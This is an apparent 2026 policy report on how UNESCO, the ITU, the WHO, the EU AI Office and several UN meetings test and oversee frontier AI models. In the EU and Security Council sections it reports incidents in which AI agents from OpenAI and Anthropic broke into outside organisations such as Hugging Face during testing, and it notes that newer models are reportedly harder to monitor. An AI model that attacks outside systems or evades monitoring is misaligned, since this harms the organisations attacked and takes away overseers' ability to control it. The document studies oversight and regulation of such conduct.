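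The researchers also asked models to judge the effects of climate policies and compared their answers with those of the En-ROADS computer simulator. Combined policies are hard to judge because their effects overlap. If a carbon price has already closed most coal plants, an extra tax on coal will achieve little. Accuracy on policy analysis fell to 33.8%, IBTimes UK reports, and EconoTimes describes the scores on combined policies as close to chance. Guessing would give about 33% if each question had three possible answers.

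A weakness of this part of the test is that the correct answers came from En-ROADS, a simulator that makes its own assumptions about technology and prices. A model that disagreed with it was not necessarily wrong about the world. But if the models had understood the subject, they should have agreed with the simulator more often than someone guessing would.

In a separate test, the models were less accurate on average in Swahili than in English. The result supports the UN Panel's advice that countries should test models in their own languages.

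*AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (Heath, 2026) quotes the report's conclusion that AI systems have "limitations as a trustworthy broker of climate information to the public". That is reasonable for people who argue with a chatbot or ask it to compare policies. The 90% figure is more relevant for someone who asks one neutral question in English.

UNESCO could do this kind of testing with the same access any user has. It needed good questions, people who knew the languages and a university partner. Unlike the results of the Network's joint tests, its results describe models that people were using in 2026. However, UNESCO can't require developers to fix the fault or let it test the next version before release.

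### How the ITU's standards can shape tests

The ITU writes technical standards, which it calls Recommendations. Companies can ignore them unless a government writes them into law or a customer puts them in a contract. Some of the newer ones explain how to evaluate AI models:

| Standard | What it covers | What testers should examine |
|---|---|---|
| F.748.44 | Benchmarks for foundation models | Understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness |
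| F.748.46 | AI agents | Perception, planning, memory and execution |
| F.748.74 | Models that handle several media, such as text and images | Perception, understanding and generation |
| F.748.77 | The whole process of assessing a foundation model | Functionality, accuracy, reliability, security, interactivity and suitability for real use |

The ITU approved the standard F.748.77 in December 2025 and published it in March 2026, according to CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models* (2026). Under the standard, a tester first decides what the assessment is for, then prepares the test environment and data, runs the model, analyses the results and may publish them. The testing tools should give consistent results, use metrics that the tester discloses, and not favour any particular model.

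The ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025) provides for both automatic and human marking. According to the ITU's *Foundation Models Evaluation & Assessment*, the test data should include multiple-choice and open questions at different levels of difficulty. The ITU has also worked on a method for measuring how fast a model responds, including how long a user waits for the first part of an answer.

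For models that handle speech, one of the ITU's measures is the word error rate, which compares a model's transcript with a correct one:

word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*,

where *S* is the number of wrong words, *D* the number of missing words, *I* the number of extra words and *N* the number of words in the correct transcript. If a model hears "do not take this medicine if you are already pregnant" and leaves out "not", it has made one error in ten words. Its error rate is 10%, which may look acceptable, but it has reversed the advice. A tester who wants to know whether the system is safe has to look at which errors it makes as well as how many.

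The ITU can influence tests by writing a standard, even though it inspects nothing itself. For example, a ministry buying a chatbot for its benefits office could require bidders to supply results from an assessment that follows F.748.77. Each bidder would hire a laboratory, which would run the tests and disclose its methods. The ministry could then compare the reports and reject a bidder whose report leaves out security.

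The reports might still be hard to compare. F.748.77 is a general framework, so two laboratories could both follow it but choose different questions. Even identical questions can produce different scores, as the Network's members found in their pilot. To avoid this, the ministry would itself have to specify the questions, the settings and the marking.

The ITU's standard for AI agents, *Requirements and evaluation methods of artificial intelligence agents* (2025), concentrates on ability. Its evaluation chapter has separate headings for perception and cognition, planning, memory and execution, but none for misuse or disobedience. A harmful agent could therefore still do well under some of these headings. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, would probably have done well on planning and execution.

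### The ITU's database of AI standards

The ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database* lists more than 870 AI standards and related publications, including some still in development, from the ITU and other bodies such as ISO and IEC. Users can search it by industry, the human activity that a system automates, and how people use the standard.

Regulators can use the database to check whether a standard already exists on a subject such as AI in hospitals. It contains no model scores and doesn't show which companies follow a standard. The number of entries is also a poor measure of progress in testing, because many AI standards cover other subjects.

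### Does the ITU test frontier models?

The ITU does not appear to have a programme that tests frontier models in 2026. It has a long-standing programme that checks whether telecommunications products follow its standards, but other organisations do most of the testing. The ITU says the programme serves networks, devices and services, and does not mention AI models.

The ITU had 16 laboratories in its register on 1 July 2026, according to its *Executive Summary of SG11 meeting* (2026). A manufacturer can have a laboratory test its product and then ask the ITU to list the product in a public database. ITU staff check the submitter's credentials but take no part in the laboratory's tests. The ITU accepts no liability for the database's contents. Products can also enter the database after an ITU test event or pilot project.

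The ITU could in theory extend this arrangement to AI models, but it would first need agreed tests and laboratories able to run them. One of its standards groups started work on a framework for AI testing only in July 2026, a few days after it held a workshop on AI benchmarking in Geneva, where participants discussed gaps in current methods.

The ITU is also beginning to consider how to assess agents. On 9 July 2026 it announced a group on trust and identity for humans and AI agents, and the group's tasks include security benchmarks and continuous assessment, according to CADE's *ITU launches focus group on trust and identity for autonomous AI agents* (2026). The ITU scheduled the group's first meeting for 30 November and 1 December in Paris, so any standard is some way off.

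The ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* describes a 2025 workshop where participants complained that testers use confusing terms, that tests often differ from real use, and that access to models is limited and unequal. One group wanted a regular dialogue on security tests for frontier models. The ITU lists further talks and technical reports as the main next steps, and no one proposed that the ITU test models itself.

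### What the WHO asks for in health care

The WHO's main guidance on general-purpose models is *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024). It covers large multi-modal models, which can take in several kinds of data, such as text and images, and produce several kinds of output. Such a model might suggest a diagnosis to a doctor, answer a patient's questions about symptoms, or write up notes for a hospital.

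The WHO wants governments to assign a new or existing agency, "as resources permit", to assess and approve AI models for health care. It also wants them to pass laws that protect patients' dignity, autonomy and privacy. It says developers should involve people other than scientists and engineers in designing their models.

The WHO's most demanding proposal is to require independent third-party audits and impact assessments, including on data protection and human rights, once a model is in use on a large scale. According to the UN Innovation Network's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health*, the auditors should publish their work and break down the results by type of user, for example by age, race or disability.

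Separate results for each group matter because an average can hide a serious problem. Suppose a health chatbot gives wrong advice to 2% of 9,000 younger users and 12% of 1,000 older ones. Overall, 300 of the 10,000 users, or 3%, get wrong advice, which is close to the rate for younger users. Only the separate figures show that older users face six times the risk.

Auditors could struggle to produce such figures. A company may not know its users' race or disabilities, and collecting that information would create a privacy risk. Auditors would also need to see the company's records of conversations. They could instead recruit volunteers from different groups and have clinicians mark the chatbot's answers, although volunteers may not use the chatbot as they would when ill.

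### What medical regulators can do with the guidance

National medical regulators can borrow from the WHO's guidance when writing rules, but their powers come from national law. There is little public evidence that any has adopted the WHO's proposal for published, independent audits of general-purpose models.

One obstacle is how countries define a medical device. In the United States and the EU, the definition depends largely on what the manufacturer intends the product to do. A company that sells software for finding tumours in X-rays usually needs the regulator's approval, but one that sells a general chatbot may not, even if millions of people ask the chatbot about their symptoms. The WHO's proposal would cover this gap if a government made it law, because it would apply to models widely used in health care.

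Another obstacle, implied by the words "as resources permit", is that a country with few doctors and a small medicines agency can't easily set up an office to assess AI models. It could rely on another country's approval, as many countries already do for medicines, but that country's regulator may have tested the model only in its own language and on its own patients.

### Has the WHO run any tests?

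The WHO does not appear to have published a benchmark or an evaluation of any frontier model. Its closest effort was a joint group with the ITU that worked from 2018 to 2023 on standard ways to evaluate AI for health. The group's members planned to collect medical test data for subjects such as skin disease and symptom checking, keep the data hidden from developers, and score the developers' systems on it.

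That group dealt mostly with specialised tools. A system that classifies photographs of moles has one task and a limited set of correct answers. A general chatbot may have to ask follow-up questions, notice an emergency and explain a drug's side effects in one conversation, so it needs a different kind of test.

The work continues through the Global Initiative on AI for Health, which the WHO set up with other UN agencies. The WHO's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Health* presents the initiative as a way to spread innovation and ethics in health care, and lists the organisation's guidance as part of its AI work. The WHO would be well placed to produce a public set of medical questions in many languages, because it has contacts with health ministries and clinicians almost everywhere. It could put these questions to public chatbots, as UNESCO did with climate questions.

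### Why the agencies work by sector and mostly through guidance

Governments created each agency for a particular field, which gives it expertise in one use of AI. The WHO can examine a chatbot's medical advice and UNESCO can examine its effect on education, but neither has a mandate to decide whether the same model is safe to release. None of the three agencies is clearly responsible for dangers such as AI agents escaping from a company's tests.

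The agencies' budgets also have to cover all their other work. In May 2025 the WHO's members approved $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, about a fifth less than first proposed, and that money has to cover vaccines and outbreaks as well as AI. The United States, long one of the WHO's largest funders, left in January 2026. It also told UNESCO in 2025 that it would leave at the end of 2026.

Running a test can be cheap, but preparing one takes skilled people. AISI, for example, spent months working on Zero Energy. Publishing guidance or working with a university, as UNESCO did for its climate study, costs an agency much less than keeping a permanent testing team.

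The agencies also need their members' consent. The ITU says it develops standards by consensus, which helps them gain acceptance in rival countries but makes them slow to agree and easy to block. In 2026, for example, the ITU consulted its members on a standard for a worldwide register of mobile phone identity numbers but did not approve it. A standard that required companies to open their most valuable models to foreign testers would face much stronger opposition.

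UN agencies can sometimes produce binding rules. The ITU's Radio Regulations govern how countries use radio frequencies, and the WHO's International Health Regulations require governments to report certain disease outbreaks. But these rules bind states, which must regulate companies through their own laws. Governments accepted the rules partly because radio interference and infections cross borders and every country gains from cooperation. Governments have not given any of the three agencies similar power over AI models.

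## The European Commission's legal power to evaluate models

The European Union's 27 member states have given the European Commission the legal power to evaluate general-purpose AI models. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a model whether or not the developer agrees, and it can fine a developer that refuses. It can't seize a closed model from a company's servers, so it relies on the company preferring to cooperate rather than pay a fine or lose the European market.

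Only the Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to Springlex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*. It does so through the AI Office, one of its departments. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sees an advantage in having a single enforcer, because the EU left enforcement of its data protection law to 27 national authorities, and it has been slow and uneven.

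Providers, the Act's term for companies that put models on the market under their own name, have had duties under these rules since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

### Which models pose "systemic risk"

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". This is the risk that the abilities of the most advanced models will cause widespread harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.

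Under Article 51 of the Act, a model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations).

A common way to estimate this number for a language model is to multiply the number of weights by the number of training tokens, and then by six. A model with 300 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens comes to 6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. A model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens comes to about 6.3 × 10²⁴, which is under it.

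Computing power is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger. A provider can therefore contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities don't pose a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also add a smaller model to the systemic-risk class, and it must update the threshold when advances in technology make that necessary.

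### What providers must test and report

Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests, and document those tests;
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model, and the equipment it runs on, against attack.

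Providers must also tell the Commission when they are developing such a model, even if they plan to publish it as open source, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Most providers follow the EU's code of practice to show that they comply. Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories and names Meta as the most prominent company that hadn't signed by May 2026. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies, and can expect more questions from the Commission.

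Many of these duties resemble those in the G7's voluntary code, but a provider that doesn't report a serious incident to the AI Office breaks the law. Companies still run most of the tests and make many of the judgements behind them. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) objects that providers don't have to disclose how they decided what "safe" means, which results count as conclusive or when to stop testing. It proposes a public list of such choices, which would let the AI Office compare companies without telling them what to choose.

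### How the Commission can get access to a model

The Commission can start by requesting information under Article 91. It may ask for the documents a provider has to keep and anything else it needs to check whether the provider complies. The Commission must state the purpose of the request, the deadline and the possible fines. A request could cover internal test results and incident records.

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may do so to check compliance when the provider's information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk in the EU. The Commission can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code.

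*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which came into force on 10 August, sets out the details of the European Commission's power to evaluate models. The Commission may request access to a model's weights, its source code and the machines that host it, and may inspect and change the system's state while using it. It can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The provider has to remove technical limits that would seriously hamper the evaluation. These could include low query limits and probably also safeguards that hide what a model can do.

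The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, which helps keep the test questions secret.

On paper, this access is deeper than national institutes usually get, and the Commission can set a deadline for it and punish a provider that misses the deadline.

### The Act's own expert panel

The Act has a scientific panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office. This panel's advice, unlike the UN Panel's, can lead to the use of legal powers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the EU panel and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

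The scientific panel alerts the Commission mainly through a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete risk in the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk class. Under RGPD's *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel*, the Commission may then use its powers to investigate. An alert needs the support of at least a simple majority of the panel, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*.

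The experts can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider if they need it for their work. The Commission decides whether to send the request. It can also appoint members of the panel to carry out an evaluation.

### Orders and fines

If the Commission finds a problem, it can use Article 93 to request that a provider meet its basic duties, such as keeping proper documentation. It can also require a provider to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised serious and well-supported concern about that risk. Because a company's documents are not enough for this kind of order, the Commission needs to be able to test models well.

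The Commission can also restrict a model's sale, or require the provider to withdraw or recall it. A provider may avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. In urgent cases, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if the evidence at first sight points to a breach of the Act.

Under Article 101, the maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a provider with a turnover of €20 billion refused to let the Commission examine its model, the Commission could fine it up to €600 million. For providers with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could in theory be fined 15% of its turnover, though the Commission has to keep every fine proportionate.

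Christoph gives a maximum fine of 1% of turnover for refusing access or information, but the text now in force sets the limit at 3%, the same as for other breaches. A lower limit could have made it cheaper to hide a dangerous model than to let the Commission find it.

Losing the European market could cost a provider more than the fine. If the hypothetical provider earned a fifth of its turnover in the EU, a ban on all its models would cost it up to €4 billion a year in sales.

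Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The provider can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission normally has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each step in its investigation restarts this five-year period, up to a total limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court.

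### The first four months of enforcement

According to the European Commission, the AI Office prefers to start by holding a "technical compliance dialogue" with companies, and it may use its formal powers if that isn't enough.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about their duties under Article 55. More than 30 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, received requests, according to Zhang (2026) in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野*, a legal analysis on the Chinese site Huxiu. The Commission didn't publish the full list of recipients.

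In October, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had broken into outside organisations during tests. It had found the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a blog post summarising a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

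The Commission has since asked more specific questions. Uuk reports that it wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the two companies have changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It has also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal proceedings can lead to a fine, but the Commission can also close them without one.

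The Commission does not appear to have completed an evaluation of any model under Article 92. It has had the power for only four months, and under the Act it is expected to ask for information before it tests a model for compliance. But it doesn't have to wait for formal proceedings, and it could already evaluate a released model if it suspected a systemic risk. Until it completes an evaluation, nobody knows how well its right of access works in practice.

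The Commission's record with large online platforms suggests that investigations could start quickly but take a long time. Under the Digital Services Act, another EU law, it opened proceedings against X within months of the rules taking effect in August 2023. Christoph notes that none of the Commission's early cases under that law led to a fine in the first year.

### Does the Act cover models in testing?

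The possible investigations depend on whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing, a legal question that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised in October. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release.

Lawyers who think the Act doesn't apply to unreleased models can point to its definition of a general-purpose model, which leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". Zhang adds that a provider is a company that places a model on the market, so someone who only builds and tests a model may not be its provider. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* also cites Article 2(8), which excludes research before release from the whole Act. On this reading, the Commission can't demand access to an unreleased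 model or punish its developer under the Act for failing to contain it.

People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. Article 55 gives this reading some support because it requires providers to assess risks that may come from a model's development as well as its release and use. Providers also have to notify the Commission while they are still developing a model with systemic risk, which would make little sense if the Act covered nothing before release.

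Despite the exemption, a company must comply once it places the model on the market, according to the passage of the Act quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024). A new test of a model already on sale is also hard to describe as research before release. These limits could matter for the agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI was already selling that model in Europe at the time.

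A company's internal use of a model may also count as placing it on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says this can happen when a provider builds a model into its own system and puts that system into service. Purely internal processes are exempt, unless the model has systemic risk. The Commission could use this rule against a company that uses a powerful unreleased model for everyday work. The rule would be harder to apply to a model still being tested, which is arguably not yet in service.

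The narrower reading fits the Act's wording better for a research model that never reaches the market. The Commission has a stronger case if it investigates how OpenAI and Anthropic manage risks while developing the models they sell, and treats the incidents as evidence of weaknesses in that process. The Court of Justice would make the final ruling if a company challenged a decision.

If the exemption covers everything before release, a developer could run its most capable agents internally for months, possibly harming European organisations, and the Commission would have no power under the Act to examine them. If it covers very little, a developer could face fines over experiments that never lead to a product, which the exemption was meant to prevent.

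### Who would do the testing

Evaluating a frontier model requires specialists, and the Commission has few of them. In May 2026, Christoph wrote that the AI Office's unit for systemic-risk models was small and that qualified independent evaluators were even scarcer. He cited a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, which recommends having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, and it gained some practical experience in the Network's third joint test.

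The Commission can hire outside experts to evaluate models. It may keep a standing list of experts, choose members of the AI Act's expert panel, or award a contract under the EU's procurement rules. But it must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any model provider in at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible protection against bias, but it could rule out some of the people who know frontier models best, because private evaluators often learn about these models by working with their developers. Experts also need good enough security to protect a company's secrets, which could exclude smaller university groups.

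In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to build more capacity to check companies' claims about matters such as computing power and test results. They argue that the most demanding duties currently depend on what providers declare about themselves. The criticism is fair, because a right to see a model's weights is of little use to an office that can't analyse them.

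Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier labs, according to Martino Lena. Such a team could notice an agent misbehaving in training weeks or months before a request for information would arrive. The Commission would need many more specialists to staff these teams, and probably a clearer legal right to examine unreleased models.

### Developers outside Europe

American and Chinese developers that place a model on the EU market must appoint an authorised representative in Europe (Hogan Lovells, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2024), so the Commission has someone to send its requests to. The maximum fine depends on worldwide turnover, so a company can't reduce it by earning little in Europe.

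The Commission has the most influence over companies with European customers, offices or bank accounts. A company with none of these could ignore a fine, and the Commission might be unable to collect it abroad. The Commission could still order the company to withdraw its model from the EU, but that would be a weak threat to a company with hardly any European sales.

Open-weight models are easier to test but harder to recall. If the AI Office finds a serious danger in one and the Commission orders a recall, the developer can remove only its own copy. People in Europe and elsewhere will still have the copies they downloaded.

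A company can also keep a model out of Europe, in which case the Commission would probably have no power to evaluate it. An agent running in California could still attack a hospital network in Spain. Virkkunen has warned that incidents like the Hugging Face attack often cross borders and are likely to happen again. Uuk reports that the EU is seeking global rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

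## What governments want the UN to do: the Security Council, the Geneva dialogue and the Bridgetown summit

Of the international bodies described so far, only the European Commission can legally require a company to open a frontier model to testers, and only if the company does business in Europe. In the second half of 2026, governments used three UN meetings to discuss what arrangements the rest of the world should have. In the General Assembly's annual debate that September, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

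Many speakers at the three meetings wanted independent testers to examine the most powerful models, but far fewer explained who the testers should be or what should happen if a company refused to give them access.

### Geneva: testing before release

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met for the first time in Geneva in July 2026. Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science minister, and Rebecca Finlay, head of the nonprofit Partnership on AI, led its work on safe and secure AI. In a joint article, they wrote that 170 countries took part (Finlay (2026), in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*). UN Secretary-General António Guterres later said that 111 of those countries had never joined a discussion of AI before. He probably meant talks outside the UN, since the General Assembly had already adopted resolutions on AI.

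The two leaders think developers should release a new system only after someone independent has tested it against agreed thresholds. Governments would have to agree on both the test and the result that counts as too dangerous. For cyberattacks, they might test whether a model can take control of a simulated company network, and count it as too dangerous if it succeeds in more than one run out of ten. The leaders also want developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents after release.

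These are the two leaders' own views. The Dialogue's formal outcome was a summary by its co-chairs, which records the discussion and does not commit any government to anything.

Bogantes Zamora and Finlay want the UN to draw up a common safety baseline from existing texts, including the G7 code, UNESCO's recommendation and technical standards. This would save years of negotiation. But the G7 set no minimum amount of testing and UNESCO specified no tests, so the UN would still have to find the thresholds elsewhere.

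They also want a formal channel between the UN's scientific panel and the diplomats before the next Dialogue in May 2027, and a trust fund to help poorer countries attend. Their most practical idea is for a few countries to run joint "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies try out products under supervision. Financial regulators already test new products across borders this way. A sandbox would give officials from a country without an institute some direct experience of testing, though companies would presumably enter only products they were willing to show.

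### The Security Council: common standards, but whose tests?

France used its September presidency of the Security Council to call a meeting on the 23rd. According to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026), this was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that AI makes expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry available to more people, which would make it a matter of international security and so the Council's business.

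Four people from outside government briefed the Council. The table lists their main proposals from Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) and Bengio's call for licensing, which Stanciuc reports.

| Speaker | Testing and standards | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN Panel | Licences for frontier AI; international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design | A common definition and a shared reporting system |
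| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks | Fast, accurate reporting; secure channels for sharing new threats |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Ways for states to assess frontier models and verify commitments; common standards for testing for misuse and loss of control | Notices about incidents that matter for global security |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Stronger global standards for monitoring | Compulsory sharing of full records of what agents did |

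At present, an official who worries about a model has to find evidence that it is dangerous. Licensing would instead require the company to show that the model was safe enough before releasing it, or perhaps before training it. The licensing authority would need its own testers, or an institute it could trust, to check the company's evidence.

Altman and Amodei both asked for common standards, and Amodei also proposed that states be able to assess capabilities themselves. Altman told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Both men's companies would benefit from common standards, since one set of tests is cheaper to pass than twenty. This benefit is no reason to reject common standards, but governments should be careful about letting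 the companies write the tests.

Bengio acknowledged that many people see the companies' warnings as a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the dangerous behaviour of the past summer. He also rejected the claim that competition forces companies to keep racing, and said they could slow down if they chose to.

Delangue's proposal came from his company's experience. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days, but could see only what happened on its own systems. METR's investigators depended on what OpenAI gave them. If OpenAI had been required to hand over the full records, other experts could have checked both accounts. But the records might contain private data and working attack methods, so governments would have to decide who could read them.

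The United States opposed giving the UN a larger role. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States had already voted against appointing the members of the UN Panel in February.

China took the opposite position, favouring international rules. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, presented as a way to cooperate on innovation, help developing countries and coordinate national rules. These aims don't include testing models. Supporting global rules also doesn't mean China would let foreign testers examine an unreleased Chinese model, which is much more to ask.

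The Council could in principle order all UN members to make their companies accept inspections, but the United States or China could veto such a decision. The September meeting was only a briefing, and it does not appear to have led to a resolution.

### Bridgetown: a framework within a year

On 23 November, Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. More than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society took part, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. The organisers left out military uses of AI and planned no negotiated outcome, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). They expected a senior American diplomat and some Chinese experts to attend.

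Guterres used the summit to propose a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists its elements:

- safety measures that all countries share;
- similar methods of testing;
- clear standards and safeguards;
- a minimum level of transparency;
- independent evaluation of advanced models, and oversight of them;
- help for countries that can't do all this alone.

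The UN Secretary-General asked governments to develop an AI risk management framework "within the next year", according to an AFP report in The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, had said before the summit that countries would use the framework to build their own safety institutions, and that it would not be a treaty or regulation.

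Guterres didn't specify whether national institutes, private auditors or a new UN body would do the independent evaluation. His other remarks fit national institutes best. He said that no single model suits every country, and that countries should work together through comparable evaluations, common terms and lessons from serious accidents. He also wanted each country to get better at checking whether AI systems work safely in local conditions.

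The timetable is ambitious, and Guterres won't be in office to enforce it because he leaves at the end of December 2026. Governments had not chosen his successor when he spoke, but he promised to advise that person to make control of AI a priority. AFP called international regulation of AI "little more than a pipe dream" because the United States and China are competing for the lead. That judgement is fair for binding rules. Governments could agree much more easily on a framework that countries can use as they like, though they could also ignore it much more easily.

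The summit issued a statement called the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) describes it as an appeal to governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants suggested regional pools of the specialised chips that run AI models, to give every country a basic level of computing power.

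Such a pool would let officials test open-weight models like Kimi K3 themselves. It would make little difference for closed models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which run on their developers' computers.

Gill also pointed out that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. A country without such a team can make only limited use of test results, because it has nobody to act on them.

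Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted small states to have more direct powers. She agreed that a frontier developer should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She would make this a condition of buying the product. A kill switch would protect Barbados if a model used by its hospitals or ministries began to misbehave, but it wouldn't stop an agent that attacked the bank from a data centre in another country.

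### Calls from Helsinki, Oslo, Paris and London

Groups of governments also launched their own initiatives. On 21 September, two days before the Security Council met, Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its signatories want companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

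The signatories address this demand for mandatory tests to companies, but a test is only really mandatory if someone other than the company can require it. Such tests would also not cover models that a developer never plans to release, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

Leaders from 20 states and the European Commission signed at the launch, including those of Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. The United States, China, the United Kingdom and France were not among the launch signatories. By 20 November, 32 states had joined.

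France pursued its own plan on 9 November, when President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, in person and by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call, which the French presidency published as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). The full text is also available from the Government of the Netherlands as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

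The signatories make more detailed promises about evaluation than the Finnish and Norwegian group. They commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared tools and methods, and see a role for the International Network in making results easier to compare. They agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold benchmarks, red-teaming methods and test results. Developers also promise to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use, which covers the kind of model that attacked Hugging Face.

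The promise about outside testing has more exceptions. Developers promise to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company could keep this promise without changing its current agreements.

The early lists of signatories differ. The Dutch government names nine countries and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but adding the Japanese company Sakana AI. By the Bridgetown summit, Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris meeting, but the United States did not sign. Google, Meta and China had not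 signed either.

The French AI safety group CeSIA criticized the Paris Call as weak. The signatories set no shared limits on risk, so two companies could get the same alarming test result and one could release its model while the other held back. The criticism is justified, although a common format for results would at least make the difference visible. To add pressure, Macron argued in a video message to the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before they can sell in a market. Governments would have to pass laws to do this, as the EU has done with the AI Act.

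Britain wants to take the subject to the G20, a group of large economies that includes both the United States and China. Britain will hold the presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- people can tell when AI goes wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
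- independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks;
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

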